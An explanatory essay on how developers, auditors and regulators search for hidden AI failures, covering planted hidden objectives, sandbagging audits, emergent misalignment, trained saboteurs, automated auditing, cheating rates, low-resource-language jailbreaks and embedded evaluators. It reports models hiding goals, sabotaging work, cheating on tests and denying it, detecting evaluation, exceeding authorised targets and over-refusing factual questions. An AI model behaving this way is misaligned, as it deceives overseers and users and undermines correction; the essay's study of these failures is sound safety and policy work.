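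## Does testing find tendencies that customers never see?

Testers can find hidden tendencies, and OpenAI and Anthropic now look for them before release. In one experiment, an Anthropic researcher identified three models that his colleagues had trained to sabotage the company's work. Auditors do much worse when a tendency appears only under an unusual condition, which is also when customers are least likely to notice it.

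Product tests can completely miss a tendency that customers never see. Suppose a model gives only enthusiastic praise to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Customers get ordinary feedback, so they have nothing to complain about. The praise contains no hate speech or dangerous instructions, so it breaks no content rule. And unless a tester mentions working at Anthropic, the model behaves normally however many questions the tester asks.

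### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden tendencies by planting one in a model and asking colleagues to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made up a list of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that recipes got higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained a model to exploit whatever flaws it believed reward models had, and to keep this aim secret. A cook who got a recipe with out-of-place chocolate might not complain, and couldn't have guessed the aim behind it.

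*AuditBench* (2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model through an API and had no access to the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

One failure is weak evidence that access decided the result, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. If runs succeeded or failed independently, just four would have a 43% chance of including at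 least one correct answer. The runs therefore probably shared some mistakes, or the pooled findings made the right answer hard to recognise.

Searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings were key to winning, which supports the view that the fourth team lacked something important. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the result may not apply to other models.

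Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, with different results on which kind of access matters. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked, including the special praise for Anthropic researchers. An auditing agent that could only converse with the models identified the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. The best tools raised this above 50% by generating a wide variety of prompts, without looking inside the model. Tools that did look inside helped mainly with the easier models, though one raised the success rate for a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models.

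The agent easily found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models showed them in nearly every reply. It often missed secret loyalties and the praise for Anthropic researchers. Customers would have noticed many of the behaviours it found easily, so this kind of auditing is least useful for finding behaviours that customers don't complain about.

The praise was, in fact, found when a tool had the model write messages as various imaginary users, some of them supposed Anthropic researchers. When the agent sent the researchers' messages back to the model, the model replied effusively. This worked because training had left a clue to the trigger in the model, so a tester could find the trigger without guessing it.

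Auditors do even worse when they have to distinguish a hidden problem from a harmless oddity. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AISI in which auditors looked for models that concealed their abilities. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after they gained more access.

### Bad code, then bad everything

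Developers can also create a hidden tendency by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, unasked and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A test of the trained task alone would check whether the code worked and perhaps whether it was secure. It might reveal the insecure code, but not the medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues kept the same code but presented it as material for a security course. A coding test would find the same weaknesses in both models, so it couldn't show which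 of them had become dangerous outside coding.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to get money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a developer checking its training data is more likely to overlook subtle errors.

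Wang and colleagues also found that further training on only about 200 harmless examples seemed to fix a model that had learned from insecure code. It no longer gave misaligned answers to their test questions.

That fix may have hidden the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained something that resembled the original training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

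Mixing harmful and harmless training examples produced a similar result. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. They asked it eight ordinary questions 100 times each and got no misaligned answers. The 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate on those questions below about 0.4%. But when they changed a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing the problem in 33 tries of the fishing version, but might never have seen it by asking only about road trips.

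The effect can be much larger. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when the system prompt asked for a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a method Anthropic has used on its own models, in which developers tell a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. The method reduced misalignment, but prompts worded like the training instruction could still trigger it, even if they meant the opposite.

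In these experiments, the trigger resembled the training data. A developer can read its own data and write test questions to match, which an outside auditor with only API access can't do. Such tests can reveal some hidden tendencies, so a developer that knows about the problem can't reasonably say that no method exists. They are less useful when the harmful examples are a few unnoticed errors among millions.

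Researchers have also begun to look for signs of the tendency inside the model. Wang and colleagues identified an internal "toxic persona" pattern that sometimes revealed misalignment before their test questions did. In the experiments on pre-existing personas, keeping a similar pattern out of the model during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Checking for such patterns might reveal a tendency whose trigger nobody has guessed, but a model that changes character only when fish are mentioned may show no internal sign of it on other prompts.

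Researchers don't yet know how often ordinary training causes emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found web documents about villains and domination that seemed related to the harmful personas. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Wang and colleagues also saw it only in limited circumstances with human-written data. But developers increasingly train on text written by other models, so the artificial examples may not be far from normal practice.

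### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, so if commercial exposure alone determined what developers test, they should have run much the same tests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. Paying customers would notice failures in three of them: following a business's instructions when a user tries to override them, resisting jailbreaks, and not making up facts. In one test, the model acted as a mathematics tutor that was not supposed to give away complete solutions. A calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor who wanted to see how the model taught fooled all but one of the models.

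The fourth area was scheming, which covers lying and secretly pursuing a goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built 13 simulated jobs to test for it. In one, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that breaking the promise would produce a much better outcome.

Anthropic tested for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It also looked for strange behaviour, such as "quasi-spiritual new-age proclamations", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

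| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models did better | Following a business's instructions | |
| OpenAI models did better | Resisting jailbreaks (o3 and o4-mini) | Fewer spiritual proclamations and less talk of AI consciousness |
| Problems on both sides | Claude refused up to 70% of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more | Flattery in every model except o3 |
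| Mixed results | Scheming, where o3 and Sonnet 4 did best | Misuse, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused concern but o3 and o4-mini did not |

Claude's refusals and o3's invented facts would annoy customers within days, but most customers would never discover that a model breaks a promise to a supervisor in an artificial emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI both had tests for that sort of behaviour anyway, and OpenAI said many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda.

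OpenAI said that the tests for spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing went beyond the subjects it "prioritize[d] internally". This suggests a gap in OpenAI's testing, though perhaps not a blind spot, because a company may do a little testing on a subject it doesn't prioritise. Anthropic's researchers had become interested in spiritual talk after seeing it in their own models, which explains the difference between the companies better than commercial exposure does.

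Some of the unusual tests were also relevant to customers' safety. In long conversations, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who appeared to be delusional. OpenAI announced its new mental health tests two months after the companies published these results. But Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI by then, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's findings prompted the new tests.

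The swap wasn't a fair comparison of the models, because OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, which may have given Claude an advantage. The companies also tested models that were already on sale, so no result could have stopped a launch. But OpenAI found its side straightforward to run, which suggests that such a swap needn't take much work.

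### How an automated auditor chooses its scenarios

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to audit other models. A person first writes a short "seed" instruction in plain language, such as a request to test whether a model would use blackmail to preserve its goals. An auditor model then plans the test and invents what it needs, such as a company, an email archive and tools with simulated results. It talks to the target model over many turns and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. A judge model then scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

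A person chooses the subject of a Petri test by writing a seed, and the auditor model fills in the details. If nobody writes a seed about special treatment for one company's researchers, that company may never come up in the tests. Petri's first version came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic admitted was too few to explore many unusual cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with AISI's red team, and any user can add seeds to it.

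Even so, an automated auditor sometimes finds behaviours it wasn't instructed to look for. During tests of Claude 4, an earlier Anthropic agent came across the model's tendency to drift into blissful spiritual conversation. The same agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Once someone has named a behaviour, a companion tool called Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) can measure how often it occurs across many generated scenarios.

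Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally for everyone else, so customers would have had little to report. The auditing tool Petri ran about 2,100 conversations from roughly 700 seeds on these models and two harmless ones. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right.

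Petri's summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded damning evidence about the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but it went unnoticed among thousands of other conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A general score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful because it can flag a problem nobody has named.

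This was easier than a real audit because Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs and the researchers hadn't trained the models to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic also has a direct interest in this particular test because it uses Claude to help build the next Claude, so the sabotage would harm it even if no customer ever heard about it.

### What the system cards report

Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That model's system card devoted 65 of its nearly 150 pages to alignment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four more kinds of failure by leading models in simulated jobs: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

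OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The test covers the research models that launch tests used to miss. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

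A model that has learned not to repeat one famous accident can still cause a different one. Six days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

A clean result also means less if the model detected that it was being tested, because it may behave differently in situations it treats as real. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo had already judged low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra to be weak evidence of its alignment or misalignment.

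### Cheating gets counted

Customers notice when a coding agent claims to have fixed a program but has only changed the test. Companies and outside testers measure this cheating closely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks where cheating was possible. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026, title translated).

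| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these companies would lose customers if their agents cheated, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google DeepMind alone has models with rates of 8% and 63%. Commercial exposure gives a company a reason to look for cheating, but it doesn't ensure that the company will fix it.

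Testers with nothing to sell also care about cheating, partly because it makes their results unreliable. UK AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI regards its figures as minimums, because the model that checked the records may have missed some cases.

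Research on cheating can also uncover tendencies that customers don't see. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. Vaid found that cheating can also spread between agents. A developer that studies cheating in order to please its customers may therefore learn about hidden tendencies with little extra effort.

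### Do hidden tendencies get similar effort?

Some tests at OpenAI and Anthropic clearly find tendencies that customers never see. Sonnet 4.5's system card had 65 pages on alignment and only 4 on reward hacking. Page counts are a crude measure of testing, because a strange finding may take more pages to explain than a thorough test with a dull result. But a company that cared only about customer complaints would hardly have paid for the testing behind those 65 pages or for the saboteur experiment.

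Outside testers don't only look for problems that customers complain about either. Gray Swan has tested 54 models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and has tested 20 models for cheating. Very few customers would notice a weakness in the weapons safeguards.

Dramatic hidden tendencies, such as sabotage, blackmail and resistance to being shut down, get the most attention. Researchers worry about them, and developers increasingly have a commercial reason to test for them. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and tells customers they can delegate work to it with more confidence. OpenAI therefore has a reason to show that the model stays within its instructions, but much less reason to check for a slight bias that doesn't affect the customer's own work.

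Suppose a purchasing assistant slightly favours suppliers from one country. Each customer gets a reasonable recommendation, and the rejected suppliers never find out why they lost. Researchers have thought of this failure: Sheshadri and colleagues included secret geopolitical loyalties among their 14 planted behaviours, though their agent often missed them. A developer could write a seed in a few minutes asking Petri to compare otherwise identical suppliers from different countries. Reading the results and deciding whether a small difference was a real preference or chance would take longer.

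## What makes anyone search where no company is exposed?

Laws, outside evaluators, independent researchers and lawsuits can get people to look for failures that cost a developer little. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices have the best chance of finding hidden tendencies and accidents in internal systems, but so far the developer decides how much they see and can redact what they publish. Failures in small languages are easier to find. Whoever looks for them needs to speak the language and have an ordinary account and some protection from bans and lawsuits.

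| Remedy | Who chooses the targets | Who pays | What access testers get | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four risks, and the developer looks for others | Developer | Full for its own staff, less for outsiders | Developer, in summary; the EU's AI Office sees the full report |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluator, within a scope agreed with the developer | Donors or the developer | Internal models, records and staff, up to limits the developer sets | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions |
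| Proposed verification bodies | Lawmakers choose the systems, and the verifier plans the tests | A separate fund | What the tests need, with an arbitrator for disputes | Verifier, in summary; an overseer sees the full report |
| Independent research | Researcher | Universities, donors or bounties | Usually what any customer gets | Researcher, sometimes after a delay |
| Liability and insurance | Whoever expects to pay for the failure | Developer or insurer | Whatever the developer or insurer arranges | Often nobody, unless a case reaches court |

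### A list with room for additions

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Code of Practice as voluntary guidance on how to meet these obligations. A developer that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the Act.

Signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for others, starting from five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. The developer then decides which of the risks it finds are systemic. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, would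 significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely through products built on the model.

Suppose a model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. This affects a fundamental right, so the developer should consider it. But cheap older models may do the same thing, so the developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and stop investigating it. The four named risks don't have to pass this test.

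In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object that discrimination and false information can cause widespread disruption whether or not they come from the most advanced models. They think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, does better because it requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights, however simple their technology. The AI Act has separate rules for sensitive uses such as education, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed these until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

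A short list is easier to enforce, though. An inspector can check whether a developer has loss-of-control tests, but would struggle to prove that the developer should have thought of one more risk. Even a named risk may get only a token search. OpenAI's framework, for example, listed manipulation without a launch-blocking test. Requiring developers to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with their reasons, would be an easy improvement. Readers could then distinguish risks the developer dismissed from those it never considered.

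### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, desks in its offices and access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact non-public information. METR may disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

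For the first major report under these terms, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Readers can see what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

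The arrangement does let METR contradict Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR (2026) had judged in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

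METR had free use of Anthropic's models for the October assessment but took no payment. An evaluator needs donors or other income to work that way. Under a different arrangement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may value good relations with a leading AI developer, much as the laboratories hired by European security vendors had reason to please their clients. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

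OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and can set its own priorities within that run.
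- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

OpenAI can ask these evaluators to redact confidential information or delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor had been switched off for a week.

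Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more of the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

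Even so, these evaluators will investigate hidden tendencies and behaviour during training, which customers seldom see. Most of that work would rank low if commercial exposure set the priorities. The agreements are also limited because OpenAI entered them voluntarily and could decline to renew them.

### When the law requires an audit

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit from 2028 by competent auditors who are independent of them, including financially. In the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic mentioned the accord when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four agreements as meeting its commitments under it, according to Mowshowitz.

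A legal duty stops a developer from cancelling audits when they become inconvenient. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that it doesn't necessarily broaden the search. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, as would the assessments every six months under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July. Most everyday harms from AI are far less severe, so an audit could be independent and thorough without covering biased hiring or bad advice in Tagalog.

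Several states have begun to recognise independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would check AI systems against set standards. California passed a law in September that lets these organisations apply for official recognition, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five organisations. A company that passes verification there can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, the kind of benefit that Anderson thought attracted some vendors to certification. A federal discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract more verifiers, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

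Kalkar and colleagues propose stronger rules, under which a verifier would write down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing. If the developer refused to provide something, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents. A separate fund would pay the verifier, so that the developer wasn't choosing and rewarding its own verifier.

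They would also extend verification to organisations that use AI, such as employers that screen applicants with it, which is a good way to reach deployment settings that a model's developer never tests. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in wider demand for such work, but their paper also acknowledges that evaluators and developers' staff often know one another and share similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Independent funding won't help an evaluator notice a failure that nobody in either group finds interesting.

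### Searching without an invitation

A researcher who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative can choose any target and publish what she finds, but she may lose her account, because many developers' terms forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of bans and lawsuits discourages research in the public interest. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that developers don't give access only to researchers they like.

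A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered what happens after someone finds a flaw. A researcher may tell one company about a trick that also works on its competitors' models, or just post it on social media. The paper proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a central service to pass reports to every affected company. The EU Code contains a limited version of these protections. Signatories should give suitable outside evaluators free access after a model's release and not take legal action against those who follow the rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

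Outsiders have already found failures that developers' testing had missed or left unfixed:

- **Private data.** In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. As they describe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, about $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 memorised passages.
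- **Small languages.** *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training text. GPT-4 complied with 53% of them in Zulu and fewer than 1% in English. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79%.
- **Hidden tendencies.** Betley and colleagues discovered that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's researchers later investigated why.

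OpenAI may have known privately about some of these problems, but each affected models or services it had already made available. The data leak shows that a company can also miss failures of a kind that would seriously harm its business. The Zulu result fits the commercial explanation better, since the test needed only a translation service and requests from an existing English collection.

All three studies tested OpenAI's models. A surprising result about ChatGPT attracts readers and citations, while one about a small company's benefits chatbot may attract neither, even if thousands of people depend on the chatbot. Outsiders can therefore neglect obscure products, just as developers do.

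Public-interest red teaming can recruit people whom companies and academic journals would overlook. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. Participants wrote prompts in English and their own regional languages, and most of the confirmed examples were in the regional languages. The models may not have failed more often in those languages, since participants may have tried them more. The exercise still produced examples that developers could turn into repeatable tests.

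Bounties pay outsiders to search for failures, and whoever offers the money picks the target. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. This was a sensible use of the money, but it gave nobody a reason to check how the model responds to a suicidal teenager writing in Swahili. A government or charity could offer bounties for the failures that developers don't pay to find.

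### Making the failure expensive

Another approach is to raise a developer's commercial exposure until it matches the harm. This works well when victims can identify the product and prove their loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did.

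That should help someone whose chatbot gave her dangerous medical advice. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant whom a model ranked unfairly, or a shopkeeper who lost customers because of an invented rumour, would have to rely on other laws.

Courts could in principle make up for untraceable harm by requiring the developer to pay more in the cases that victims prove. The usual economic rule is to divide the harm by the chance that the company has to pay. Suppose a biased AI purchasing assistant costs each of 1,000 suppliers $5,000, and only one can prove it. A court would have to award that supplier 1,000 times its loss to make the developer pay for the full $5 million of harm. Few courts would do this. If no supplier ever finds out, the developer pays nothing, whatever the multiplier.

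Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a similar remedy for harms too large for any company to pay. Courts would award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a disaster. If one in a thousand accidents of a certain kind would cause $500 billion in damage, the developer would owe an extra $500 million for each small one. It would then pay while it still had the money, which partly avoids the judgment-proof problem. But nobody can reliably estimate those odds, and some disasters may happen without small accidents first.

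Insurers can also make companies search. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected its customers' boilers because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer could demand tests before offering cover. But it would need to know which failures to look for, and it has no record of claims for a tendency that no customer has noticed. Insurers can instead refuse the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

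Unlike a lawsuit, a fine doesn't require a victim, so a regulator could fine a developer simply for failing to run a required test. But the regulator would first have to name the test, so these fines have the same blind spots as the regulator's list of required tests.

### Three failures that exposure tends to miss

**Latent dispositions.** The EU Code's loss-of-control category should lead developers to test whether a model sabotages work or tries to escape oversight, but not whether it slightly favors one supplier over another. Evaluators inside the company can look for both, because they may be able to search training records and read the model's private reasoning. They still need a method, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety has got ahead of the science. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model that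 does well on alignment tests is well behaved or has merely learned to pass them.

Liability gives a developer little reason to look for a disposition before it causes a harm that somebody notices. Outside researchers can discover dispositions, as Betley and colleagues did, if developers let them train models as well as talk to them.

**Small languages.** Testing in small languages requires no special access, so independent researchers and public red teaming could do it well. A regulator could also set a simple minimum, such as 300 varied tests per language. Passing all 300 would be enough to rule out failure rates above about 1%. Covering 100 languages would take 30,000 tests, which is cheap for a large developer, though native speakers would have to check a sample of the translations and add local slang. OpenAI's four agreements don't assign anyone this work. Lawsuits are a weak incentive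 too, since speakers of small languages may live in poorer countries, far from the courts where the developer does business.

**Use inside the developer.** Independent researchers can't test a model they don't know exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators have made more progress from inside developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

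Transluce's agreement has its most serious gap where no company is exposed. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, but if they find that it behaves badly, they can tell OpenAI's board committee and not the public. Liability applies when an internal model harms another company, as happened with Hugging Face, but not when a firewall stops a model from breaking out, although that near miss may be just as informative.

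### What developers object

Developers have good reasons to resist some of these measures. Outside testing takes staff time and computing power, and a small company might struggle to afford an annual audit. But METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took only about half a year of one person's work, plus the time Anthropic's staff spent helping. Illinois limits its audits to large developers, which can afford them. It would make more sense for smaller companies to share tests and pay for them through a common fund.

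The confidentiality objection is stronger, since published details could help criminals or competitors. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators work in secure systems and publish only a summary, while an oversight body receives everything. This would protect real secrets without letting the company alone decide what counts as one. But secrets could also leak from the oversight body, so it would need security as good as the developer's.

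Developers can also argue that testing for unlikely failures takes time away from testing for common ones, and this is sometimes right. A law that required tests for fifty obscure risks might produce fifty superficial tests and less work on data leaks. But spending a small, rotating share of the testing budget on unlikely failures does little to weaken protection against familiar ones, and outside researchers needn't use the developer's testing time at all. The objection is strongest where nobody has a working test yet. Paying researchers to develop one would then be better than making a developer certify that it has looked for the failure.
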